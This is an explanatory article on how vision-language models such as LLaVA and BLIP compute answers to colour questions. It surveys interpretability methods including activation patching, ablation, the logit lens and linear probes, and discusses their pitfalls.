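# How vision-language models compute answers to questions about colour and other visual attributes

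## From an image and a question to a colour word

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs combine two parts that were developed separately. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a large language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One of the simplest tasks for a VLM is answering an attribute question, which asks about a property of something in the image, such as its colour, size, shape or material. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies which internal parts of a network cause its behaviour, often start with colour questions when they study how visual information reaches an answer.

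Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, illustrate the problem with an image of a white cat and a brown dog and the question "What is the color of the dog?" To answer "brown", the model has to connect the colour to the dog, because detecting colours alone would leave both white and brown as possible answers.

### Through a LLaVA-type model

Yu and Ananiadou studied LLaVA, a model family that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented its successor, LLaVA-1.5, whose design is simple enough to follow from end to end.

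LLaVA-1.5 takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder divides the image into a 24 by 24 grid of square patches and computes one vector for each of the 576 patches. The encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that it has 24 layers. These layers exchange information between patches, so the vector for a patch on a dog's ear can also carry information about the rest of the dog or about a cat beside it.

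A projector then converts each vector to the format of the language model's word vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, the projector is a small two-layer network. The original LLaVA used a single matrix $W$, so that $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ is the result. The converted vectors are the image tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes them as "visual words" because they occupy the same vector space as text tokens, though an image token need not match any particular word.

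The question passes through the language model's ordinary tokenizer and embedding matrix, which yield one vector per text token. The model puts the two lists end to end. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the combined sequence as

$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}]$$

where each $p$ is an image token, each $e$ is the embedding of a text token, and $T_v$ and $T_t$ count the two kinds. In LLaVA-1.5, $T_v$ is 576.

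This sequence enters the language model, which in the 7-billion-parameter version is Vicuna-7B, with 32 layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP sublayer, which transforms each position separately. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The image comes before the question, so the question tokens can use information from the image tokens, but not the reverse. Vicuna therefore processes the 576 image tokens identically in all 32 layers whether the user asks about the dog or the cat, so any selection between the two animals has to happen at the text positions.

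At the last token of the prompt, the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the word with the highest score comes next. Whether that word is the colour depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues asked an early-stage LLaVA for the colour of a man's shirt, and it replied "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When they added the instruction to answer "using a single word or phrase", it replied "Yellow." The short format is useful for interpretability because researchers can look for the colour decision at the last token of the prompt, instead of several words into a sentence.

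The language model needs little adjustment to handle such input. Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector for nine combinations of encoder and language model, keeping both of those frozen. An automatic judge rated the resulting captions 6.0 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for the fully trained Qwen2-VL-7B. A language model can therefore process image tokens at least moderately well using what it learned from text, which is one reason to look for the colour mechanism among attention heads that existed before the model was given any images.

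### Models that read the image by cross-attention

Other VLMs never place the image in the text sequence. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) distinguishes VLMs that use a projection, like LLaVA, from those that use cross-attention, in which text positions look up information in a separate list of image vectors. BLIP, from 2022, uses cross-attention. According to *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023), BLIP encodes the image as 577 patch embeddings, and a question encoder draws on them while it processes the words. The encoder outputs question vectors that already contain visual information, and a separate decoder turns these into the answer. For BLIP to answer "brown", information about the colour therefore has to reach the question tokens before the decoder starts.

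InstructBLIP (2023) inserts a module called a Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former condenses the patches into a smaller set of vectors and, as *MMNeuron* (2024) notes, extracts image features according to the instruction. The language model may therefore receive different image vectors for the dog question and the cat question, which cannot happen in LLaVA. A result about the layer at which LLaVA picks out the dog has no direct equivalent in InstructBLIP, because the Q-Former may already have done part of the selection. Wang and colleagues observe that interpretability research has concentrated on projection-based models because these usually perform better, so most of what researchers know about colour answers concerns that design.

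### The equations

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of writing a transformer's computation that later work on VLMs has largely adopted. Its central object is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Write $h_i^l$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

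where $A_i^l$ is the output of the attention sublayer and $F_i^l$ that of the MLP sublayer. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. The final vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything that every layer has added, and information stays in the stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

In Yu and Ananiadou's prompts, the last token is part of the "A:" that follows the question, and its embedding holds no information about any animal. MLP sublayers cannot move information between positions, so any information about the dog's colour in this image must reach the last token through attention. MLP sublayers may then strengthen or reshape it.

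The attention sublayer itself divides into heads that work in parallel and whose outputs add up. For head $j$ in layer $l$, the output at the last position $T$ is

$$o_{j,T}^{l} = \sum_{p=1}^{T} \alpha_{j,T,p}^{l}\, O_j^l V_j^l h_p^{l-1}$$

with attention weights

$$\alpha_{j,T,p}^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}_p\left(Q_j^l h_T^{l-1} \cdot K_j^l h_p^{l-1}\right)$$

The second formula gives the query-key match. The matrix $Q$ turns the last token's vector into a query, $K$ turns the vector at each position $p$ into a key, and their dot product measures how well they match. The softmax converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the first formula, the matrices $V$ and $O$ together form the value-output map, which determines what the head copies from each position it attends to. The head's output is a weighted average of the resulting vectors, using the softmax weights. Elhage and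 colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies.

Suppose a head puts a total attention weight of 0.7 on the image tokens covering the dog, 0.1 on those covering the cat and 0.2 on everything else. If its value-output map turns the dog patches into a vector that favours "brown" and the cat patches into an equally strong vector that favours "white", the head adds about seven times as much support for "brown" as for "white". If the question is changed to ask about the cat, the value-output vectors stay the same in LLaVA, because its image tokens do not depend on the question, and only the attention weights can change. A head that copies colour directly from the image to the last token can therefore switch between dog and cat only through the query-key match.

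There are many candidates. Yu and Ananiadou count 1,024 heads in LLaVA, 32 in each layer. With 576 image tokens, a single layer's attention output at the last token sums more than 18,000 value-output vectors from the image alone. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP sublayers, and reported much less success with MLPs. The algebra carries over to a 32-layer model, but whether each term has a readable meaning has to be tested.

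To produce a word, the model multiplies the final vector at the last token by the unembedding matrix $E_u$, which has one row per vocabulary item:

$$Y = \mathrm{softmax}(E_u h_T^{L})$$

The product of the "brown" row with $h_T^L$ is the logit of "brown", its score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Because $h_T^L$ is a sum, the difference between the logits of "brown" and "white" is also a sum, with one term for each head and each MLP sublayer. Researchers can use these terms to estimate how much a given head raises one colour's logit relative to the other's. The split is approximate because these formulas omit a normalisation step that rescales vectors inside the model.

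The same matrix gives the logit lens. Researchers take a vector from the middle of the network, apply the unembedding as if the model stopped there, and look at the top-scoring words:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_i^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}(E_u h_i^{l})$$

The logit lens might return "brown" or "dog" for an image token on the dog. It might also return fragments of unrelated words, which is weak evidence that the colour is missing. Krojer and colleagues gave GPT-5 a marked image patch with the five best descriptions from a lens and asked whether any of them fitted. Across 15 VLMs, GPT-5 judged 24% of image tokens interpretable with the logit lens and 68% with their own method, which compares an image token with the internal vectors of words in caption sentences rather than with the output vocabulary. GPT-5 agreed substantially with human raters (Cohen's κ of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it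 also accepted words that described something elsewhere in the picture, so neither percentage measures how often a patch records its own colour.

### Kinds of colour question

Researchers ask about colour in several forms, and the forms make different demands on the model. *GQA* (2019), a large set of questions about real photographs, provides a catalogue of them. Here are four of its forms, with examples about the cat and the dog:

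| Task | Example | Answer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an attribute | What color is the dog? | brown | a colour word that the prompt does not contain |
| Choosing between values | Is the dog brown or white? | brown | one of two words already in the prompt |
| Comparing objects | Do the dog and the cat have the same color? | no | the colours of both animals and a comparison |
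| Verifying a claim | Is the dog white? | no | a match between the question's colour and the dog's |

A head that raises the score of "brown" helps directly with the naming question. It could only help indirectly with the verification question, where the output is "yes" or "no". A guess is also more likely to be correct when there are only two possible answers. Liu and colleagues report that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, which its training data had hardly covered, so a correct "yes" from that model is poor evidence that it processed the colour.

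Results on "attribute questions" are not always about colour. For example, *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) studies GQA questions of the type "query attribute", but the subtype it selects asks about position.

### Why colour

Researchers often study colour partly because models are good at it. Palit and colleagues tested BLIP on three categories of the COCO-QA dataset and found 80.23% accuracy on colour, 26.30% on location and 3.27% on counting. They chose colour because they wanted to explain something the model does well. The gap in accuracy exaggerates the difference in ability, since BLIP often wrote digits where the dataset had number words, and it also phrased locations differently. Colour questions largely avoid this mismatch because a short list of common words covers most answers, so researchers can score them by exact match and follow one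 or two logits through the network.

Colour is also easy to change on its own, whereas replacing the dog with a horse alters shape, texture and size along with identity. Wang and colleagues use a segmentation tool to isolate the relevant region and edit only that region. They still discarded about 10% of their edits to attributes, objects and relations, because the change had failed or had altered other parts of the image.

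A language model can recall the colour of many objects without an image, such as the red of strawberries. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) use 469 images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and ask either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. The visual evidence conflicts with memory, and the question determines which one gives the right answer for the same image. The brown dog would not work for this test because dogs have no single usual colour.

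Findings about colour may not apply to other kinds of visual question. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) compares colour with spatial relations in ten models, and the effects it measures peak four to eight layers earlier for colour.

### What an explanation has to show

To explain mechanistically why a model answers "brown", researchers have to show that the colour information is present inside the model and that the model uses it, and identify which component uses it and how. They also have to show that the explanation holds for new images and other models.

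Presence is the easiest to establish. Researchers can detect it with the logit lens or with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from internal vectors. But Palit and colleagues raise the general objection that a probe may succeed on information that plays no part in the answer, and Wang and colleagues add that probes can pick up accidental correlations. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes a practical example of the gap between presence and use, known as "seeing but not believing", in which a VLM registers the relevant visual cue internally but doesn't make full use of it in its answer.

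To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers must change something inside the model and observe whether the answer changes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this requirement to distinguish mechanistic work from the older study of probes and attention maps. Lietzow and colleagues rely on two such interventions. Activation patching swaps in a vector from another run to test whether a component can restore a behaviour. Ablation removes a component's output to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

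Intervening on a whole layer of LLaVA does not show which component is responsible, because each layer has 32 heads and an MLP sublayer. Even a correct list of the responsible heads would not explain what each one does. One head might add the word "brown" to the stream while another changes what later heads attend to, and ablating either could produce the same wrong answer. Lietzow and colleagues therefore also analyse where each head attends and which words its output makes more likely.

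It is harder to show that these findings generalise, partly because of how researchers choose their examples. Lietzow and colleagues analyse only images for which the unmodified model gives the expected answer to both of their questions. Wang and colleagues keep only cases where the model is right on the original image and wrong on the edited one. These filters are sensible because there is little point in tracing a colour answer that the model never gets right, but the resulting accounts may not explain the model's errors.

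As for other models, much of the evidence comes from these families:

| Model family | Year | How the image enters | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 2022 | cross-attention | Palit and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP | 2023 | Q-Former | Wang and colleagues |
| LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | projector | Yu and Ananiadou; Wang and colleagues |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2024 | projector | Lietzow and colleagues |
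| PaliGemma with Gemma 2 | 2024 | projector | Lietzow and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2025 | projector | Lietzow and colleagues |
| InternVL3, Gemma 3 | 2025 | projector | *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* |

All of them are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The interventions require reading and overwriting vectors in the middle of a computation, which the public interfaces of closed commercial models do not allow.

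## Testing causes by swapping internal activations

Activation patching tests whether a particular internal vector affects a model's answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copy a vector from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. Suppose one image shows a white cat and a brown dog, and an edited copy shows the same scene with a white dog. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs, which work as follows for the question "What is the color of the dog?":

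1. In the clean run, the model processes the brown-dog image and the researcher stores its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the white-dog image and the researcher records the logits of the possible answers.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the white-dog image again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen vector with its stored counterpart from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

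The researcher compares the patched run with the corrupted run. If the answer moves from "white" towards "brown", the swapped vector carries information that distinguishes the two dogs, and later parts of the model use it. Repeating the third step for many vectors shows where in the model a swap affects the answer.

The swapped vector can be the residual stream at one position, the output of an MLP sublayer or the output of a single attention head. Patching the residual stream separately at each image token and layer of LLaVA-1.5 would take 576 × 32 = 18,432 patched runs for one pair of images, so researchers usually patch groups of tokens or whole sublayers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large units and then moving to smaller ones. It also describes path patching, in which the swapped vector affects only one chosen later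 component. This can show whether a head changes the answer directly or through another head.

### Measuring the effect

The usual measure starts from the logit difference. For the two dogs it is

$$D = \mathrm{logit}(\text{brown}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{white})$$

The restoration score expresses the effect of a patch as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

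Suppose $D$ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after patching. The patch raises $D$ by 4.5, and the clean and corrupted runs differ by 6, so $R = 4.5/6 = 0.75$. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. The score is negative if the patch pushes the model further towards "white". Some researchers call the numerator the indirect effect and the denominator the total effect.

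The flip rate is a simpler measure: the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's answer to the one that the other run supports. The invented patch above would count as a flip because $D$ went from negative to positive. A patch that raised $D$ from −2 to −0.5 would have a restoration score of 0.25 but would not count as a flip. Flip rates can therefore miss a single head's contribution when it is too small to change the answer alone.

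The success rate of a single patching experiment also depends on how success is defined. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) patched states from images of ordinary objects, such as a yellow banana, into runs on recoloured ones, such as a blue banana. In LLaVA-NeXT, patching changed the answer at all for 96% of 100 images, but changed it from the visible colour to the remembered one for only 60%. Among the images where the model had named the visible colour before patching, that share was 82%.

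Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the correct answer. If a head raises the logits of all colour words equally, its contribution cancels in $D$, as it should when the question is why the model chose brown over white. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of their experiments on the language model GPT-2 small, the correct word had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head that works against the correct answer could lower it by at most 0.03. One such head showed up in the logit difference but not in the probability.

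### Choosing the second run

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only components that process what differs between the two inputs. Swapping activations between the brown-dog and white-dog runs won't reveal the components that detect a question about colour, since these do the same thing in both runs. The choice of second run therefore determines which components the experiment can find.

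| Second run | What stays the same | What a successful patch can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image tokens | the question | any information from the image that the answer needs |
| A matched image that differs in one property | the question and the general content of the scene | that property, along with any accidental differences between the images |
| The same image with one region edited | the question and the pixels outside the region | the edited property |
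| The same image with a different question | the image | the effect of the question on how the model uses the image |

Matched images are easiest to obtain when a simple edit changes the answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) flips images horizontally, which swaps "left" and "right" but keeps the task about equally difficult. It keeps only pairs for which the model answers both versions correctly, because activations patched in from a run with a wrong answer would be hard to interpret. Flipping would not work for questions about colour, because it doesn't change an object's colour.

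Testing colour requires an edit to the image, like the segmentation-based edits of Wang and colleagues. Even a perfect edit to one region also changes tokens outside it, because the vision encoder mixes information between patches. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) swaps activations only at the image tokens that overlap an edited region. In early layers, this recovers much of the edit's effect but generally not all of it, perhaps partly because of this mixing.

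When only the question changes between two runs of a LLaVA-type model, the image tokens are identical in both, so swapping them does nothing and any effect must come from the text positions. Lietzow and colleagues use this contrast between questions at the last token to study what determines whether a model answers with the visible or the remembered colour.

### Why noise is risky

Noise is the most convenient corruption because it needs no second image. The researcher adds random numbers to the image tokens until the model can no longer answer. But the resulting vectors may be unlike any the model processed in training, which may make the later layers behave in ways they never would on a real image.

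Zhang and Nanda demonstrated this with text. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small has a few heads, known as name movers, that attend from the last token to the correct name and copy it. On normal sentences, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads still attended to the correct name, now "John". Adding noise to the second "John" removed the information and also disturbed the mechanism that uses it, so the heads divided their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

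Because of this disturbance, restoring the outputs of the earlier heads that direct the name movers brought back only about half of the logit difference after noise (a score of 0.49), compared with all of it after name replacement (1.04). A low restoration score under noise can therefore mean either that the patched component is unimportant or that the noise has damaged something downstream of it. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that with slightly less noise than the original method used, a language model can sometimes still answer correctly, which leaves nothing to restore.

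Zhang and Nanda do not claim that all findings from noise are illusory, and they tested only language models of up to 6 billion parameters. For images, *Where To Look?* (2026) compares noise from a diffusion model with blurring, and measures how well the causally important parts of the vision encoder correspond to relevant regions of the image. In LLaVA-NeXT the correlation was 0.04 with noise and −0.02 with blur. The sign changed with the type of corruption, but the relationship was very weak in both cases.

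### Causal tracing in BLIP

Palit and colleagues brought the method to VLMs in 2023 by adapting causal tracing, a noise-based form of patching that Meng and colleagues had developed to study factual recall in language models. Palit's team asked BLIP colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?", about photographs from COCO-QA, and corrupted all 577 patch embeddings by multiplying them by random noise centred on 1. They tried standard deviations from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, because too little noise made restoration trivial and too much made it impossible.

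They then restored one token's state at one layer at a time, in the question encoder and in the answer decoder, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. Averaged over 200 colour questions, restoration had substantial effects only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three of the decoder's 12 layers.

Palit and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effects are concentrated in the final layers. BLIP may process vision and language separately until those layers, or the final layers may override earlier ones that still contribute weakly. BLIP's design makes the second explanation more likely. The question encoder reads the image through cross-attention at many layers, so a question token restored in a middle layer still takes in corrupted image information in the layers that follow. Restoring a token in the last layer avoids this. The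 concentration of effects is therefore weak evidence that colour information reaches the question tokens only in the late layers.

### NOTICE and semantic image pairs

Golovanesky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with what they call semantic image pairs, which are two real images that differ in one labelled concept, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In a separate experiment, their pipeline, NOTICE, also corrupts the text by replacing the question's two answer options with wrong options of the same token length from another example.

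They applied it to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B on three datasets. SVO-Probes has image pairs that differ in a subject, verb or object, MIT-States pairs objects with states, including colours, shapes and textures, and the third dataset has black-and-white photographs of facial expressions. Every question offers two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?". BLIP correctly answered 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions, 44.6% of the MIT-States questions and 66.1% of the questions about faces. LLaVA scored 40.9%, 67.8% and 79.3%. Scores could fall below 50% because answers had to match exactly, including capitalisation and verb form. For each task, they analysed 500 questions that BLIP had answered correctly, half of which listed the correct option first. The SVO-Probes results therefore describe BLIP only on the small share of questions it got right.

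With noise, only the last MLP layers appeared to matter, much as in the earlier BLIP study, but with semantic image pairs, middle layers mattered too. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the second result partly because it agrees with research on language models, but that agreement is not independent evidence about VLMs. A better argument is that they got a similar result from BLIP when they made the second image by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint part of the original photograph.

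They then patched individual heads and called a head universal if its effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations above average across the tasks. BLIP had three such heads, which they classified by looking at where each one attends in the image:

- Head 0 in layer 3 attends to the object that a word names. The researchers call this object detection, and it was the only one of the three to matter for both image and text corruption.
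- Head 3 in layer 5 attends away from that object on SVO-Probes and MIT-States, which they call object suppression.
- Head 11 in layer 0 reduces attention to outliers, a few uninformative patches that attract very high attention from most heads. They call this outlier suppression. The head mattered only when the text changed.

In LLaVA, patching heads at the correct option in the question changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, while patching them at "Assistant:", the end of the prompt, changed it by up to 0.4. At this position, the researchers found six or seven universal heads (the paper gives both counts) that mattered for both images and text, and all of them mainly suppressed outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads in BLIP connect words to the relevant image regions, whereas self-attention heads in LLaVA do not.

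The evidence for LLaVA is narrower than this conclusion. The researchers explain only what the heads that mattered for both kinds of input do. They list another twelve that mattered only when the image changed, and a head that fetches visual details would be more likely to belong to that group. They also examined attention from the end of the prompt, so they would have missed a head that connects a question word to its object earlier in the sequence. In any case, some of LLaVA's self-attention heads must carry image information to the text.

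### Where to patch in different architectures

Researchers still use noise despite these objections. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied why models report objects that are not in the picture. They added noise to the image tokens of five models from four families, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens. The same procedure works on any image, whereas matched pairs would have required a second image for each of the 1,000 questions they used per model. They checked that the noise reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance for a yes/no question.

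The four model families need different code because images enter them in different ways. LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL3 use a projector, so the researcher can corrupt and restore vectors at the image positions. Llama-3.2-Vision takes in the image through cross-attention in 8 of its 40 layers. Patching a text token in this model can restore the image information the token has already received, but the next cross-attention layer may add information from the corrupted image again.

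Like a projector model, Qwen3-VL places image tokens in the sequence, but it also adds further encoder features to them inside each of its first three layers. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) points out that replacing the image tokens at the input of the first layer is not enough, because the next two layers add features from the input being replaced. An experimenter who overlooked this might underestimate how much the image tokens matter.

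### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying a clean vector into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is enough to restore the answer, not whether it is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common step from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism", because other components might have the same effect. To test necessity, researchers damage a component in the clean run, either by copying in a corrupted vector, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or by ablation.

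The two kinds of test can give different results. If two heads each deliver "brown" to the last token, and either one is enough for the correct answer, restoring one head in the corrupted run brings "brown" back, but ablating one in the clean run changes nothing. If instead an MLP neuron raises the logit of "brown" only when it receives input from both heads, restoring one head has no effect, but ablating one makes the answer wrong. A researcher who ran only one kind of test would miss both heads in one of these cases.

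Redundancy of this sort is common. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which take over when another head fails. The backups might make up for about 70% of the original head's lost contribution to the correct logit. Liu, Zhong and colleagues found overlap in VLMs as well. When they restored a group of components together, the effect was on average only 0.32 times the sum of the individual effects, so restoration scores for single components can't be added to get their joint effect.

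The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, an arbitrary choice that can push the model's activations outside their normal range, as noise does. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset. For a head that carries colour information, mean ablation would remove the evidence for brown over white but keep whatever the head adds for every image.

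Liu, Zhong and colleagues used zero ablation to test the components that had supported correct answers. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 51% in all five models, and they take this as evidence that the components are needed for the task. However, they removed between 11 and 29 sublayers at once. In InternVL3-8B, they removed 21 of the language model's 56 attention and MLP sublayers, which could disable the model for almost any task. Their control with randomly chosen components only reduced outputs to a quarter or a half of their normal size. When they halved the outputs of the supporting components, accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points in any model. The components may still be necessary, but a fair test would compare removing them with removing the same number of random ones.

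### Why replacing everything localises nothing

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a vector patched in from a late layer of the clean run already reflects clean versions of everything before it. A high restoration score for a late head may therefore only mean that information about the colour had reached that head, even if an earlier component selected it.

This problem becomes total when a researcher replaces the states of all tokens at one layer. In a LLaVA-type model, everything after layer $l$ depends only on those states:

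$$y = G_l(h_1^l, h_2^l, \dots, h_T^l)$$

Here $y$ is the model's output and $G_l$ stands for all the remaining layers, which are the same in both runs. If every $h_i^l$ comes from the brown-dog run, the patched run repeats the brown-dog run from layer $l$ onwards and produces the same output. The restoration score is therefore exactly 1 at every layer, regardless of where the model works out the colour.

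Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used this kind of patch on nine models, at layers where the visible colour begins to overtake the remembered one in the logit lens. The patch flipped 60% to 84% of answers, which they present as causal support for their choice of layers. But the same replacement at any other layer should have given about the same result. The patch only exchanges the model's response to one image for its response to the other, so the flip rate depends on how often the model says "blue" for the blue banana and "yellow" for the yellow one.

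The partial patches by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues are more informative. Replacing only the image tokens flipped 51% to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text tokens flipped at most 2%. At the chosen layers, then, the image tokens still held colour information that later layers would use. Patching only the last token flipped 0% to 1%, which they take to mean that the usual last-token method does not work for VLMs. That conclusion is too general, because at a middle layer the last token can still read from the unpatched image tokens and lose the effect of the patch. In the final layer, a last-token patch must succeed because the model computes its answer from that vector. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* reports this pattern in three models, where last-token patches became highly effective in late layers.

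To locate a computation, researchers therefore have to patch only some positions and compare layers. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) patches the image tokens, the object words in the question and the last token as separate groups. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that if the only groups are image tokens and text tokens, damaging the image tokens at a layer is the same intervention as restoring the text tokens there, so agreement between the two results is not a second piece of evidence. Copying corrupted image tokens into the clean run and copying clean text tokens into the corrupted run both produce a state with corrupted image tokens and clean text tokens, so the rest of the computation is identical.

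## Where the colour is recorded in the image tokens

The patching results of Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that image tokens in the middle layers hold colour information that later layers use. Because they replaced all the image tokens at once, their experiment can't show whether the dog's colour sits on the dog's own patches, or in what form. Other researchers have tried to read the colour directly at successive stages. In a LLaVA-type model, these stages form a chain:

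$$\text{image} \rightarrow Z_v \rightarrow H_v \rightarrow h^1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow h^L$$

As before, $Z_v$ and $H_v$ are the outputs of the encoder and the projector, and $h^l$ here is all the image tokens after layer $l$ of the language model. Since the question comes after the image, each stage depends only on the one before it, so no stage can regain information about the image that an earlier stage lost. If the dog's actual colour is recoverable at layer 30, every earlier stage must have contained it in some form. But later stages can make the colour easier to read, so a method that first detects it at layer 20 may be detecting a change in how the colour is encoded.

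### How a linear probe works

Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, probed five vision encoders for the usual colours of objects. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They collected up to five images of each of 708 kinds of object, ran them through a frozen encoder, and averaged the patch vectors at each layer into one vector $h$ per image.
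2. They labelled each kind of object with one of ten colours, such as yellow for bananas.
3. They trained a classifier, $p(\text{colour} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ has one row of weights for each colour.
4. They tested the classifier on kinds of object that it had not seen in training.
5. They compared its accuracy with the 13.98% that a classifier would get by always choosing white, the most common label.

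A control task is a further check on what the classifier has learned. The researcher gives each kind of object a random colour, for example purple for every banana, and trains the same classifier again. If it does well on new images of the same kinds of object, it can recognise bananas and memorise their label, so a high score with the real labels would be weak evidence that the vectors encode colour. Testing on unseen kinds of object, as Chen and colleagues did, guards against this, because learning a random label for bananas doesn't help the classifier predict the label for lemons.

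Even a well-controlled probe can't show that the model uses the information, because the probe's matrix $W$ is not part of the model. Suppose the probe separates brown from white along a direction $w$. If an attention head's value-output map sends that direction to zero ($OVw = 0$), moving an image token along $w$ doesn't change what the head copies from it. If $w$ had no effect on any later component, the probe would still succeed, but the answer would not depend on the information it detected. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the colour may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

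### Colour in the vision encoder

The encoder of a LLaVA-type model never receives the question, so it has to record the colours of both the cat and the dog. Some experimental encoders do receive the question, such as the vision transformer in *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models*, which groups its image representations according to what is asked.

At CLIP's best layer, Chen and colleagues' probe predicted the right colour for about 76% of objects. When they converted the images to greyscale and evened out the brightness, accuracy fell to 41.5%, so the probe's accuracy had depended heavily on visible colour. Accuracy was still three times the baseline, even though the images contained no colour. DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, reached 43.8%, so predicting colour from greyscale images does not require training on captions.

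The likely explanation is that the probe partly detects the kind of object in the image. Chen and colleagues checked this with greyscale versions of recoloured objects. Probes predicted the object's usual colour well above the baseline, but did little better than the baseline on the colour it had been given in the recoloured image. On ordinary photographs, then, a probe that predicts "red" for a strawberry may have detected the strawberry rather than its colour. Tests can avoid this problem by using objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, or objects that come in several colours, such as a brown dog.

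Two other papers report results on CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses. *VLM's Eye Examination* (2024) investigates why VLMs are less sensitive to green than to other colours by measuring how similar the encoder's patch vectors are for different colours. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits the weights of attention heads into separate directions and matches each to a short phrase. In one head, four leading directions match phrases for red, purple, blue and orange. This suggests that the encoder has parts devoted to colour, although weights alone can't show how much a VLM relies on them.

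CLIP also produces a single embedding of the whole image for comparison with captions, and colour weighs heavily in it. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP recognised 81.02% of fruit in ordinary colours but only 51.25% in unusual ones. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, generated images of a single shape on a plain background and tested which colour word CLIP matched to "The color of the object is". The results depended on whether the colours were chromatic, meaning anything other than white, grey or black:

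| Shape | Background | Matched the shape's colour | Matched the background's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| chromatic | white, grey or black | 92.85% | 4.61% |
| chromatic | chromatic | 83.41% | 16.50% |
| white, grey or black | chromatic | 0.15% | 99.83% |

By this measure, CLIP would probably match a white cat on a green lawn to "green". LLaVA may still keep the white, because it takes the patch vectors instead of the whole-image embedding, and Arias and colleagues tested a different version of CLIP, with a convolutional image encoder. The weakness could also be in how CLIP matches images to the word "white". Their other main result suggests that matching plays a large role. When the image was a colour word printed in a different colour on white, CLIP chose the written word 81.11% of the time and the colour of the print 16.72%.

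### Overlapping features

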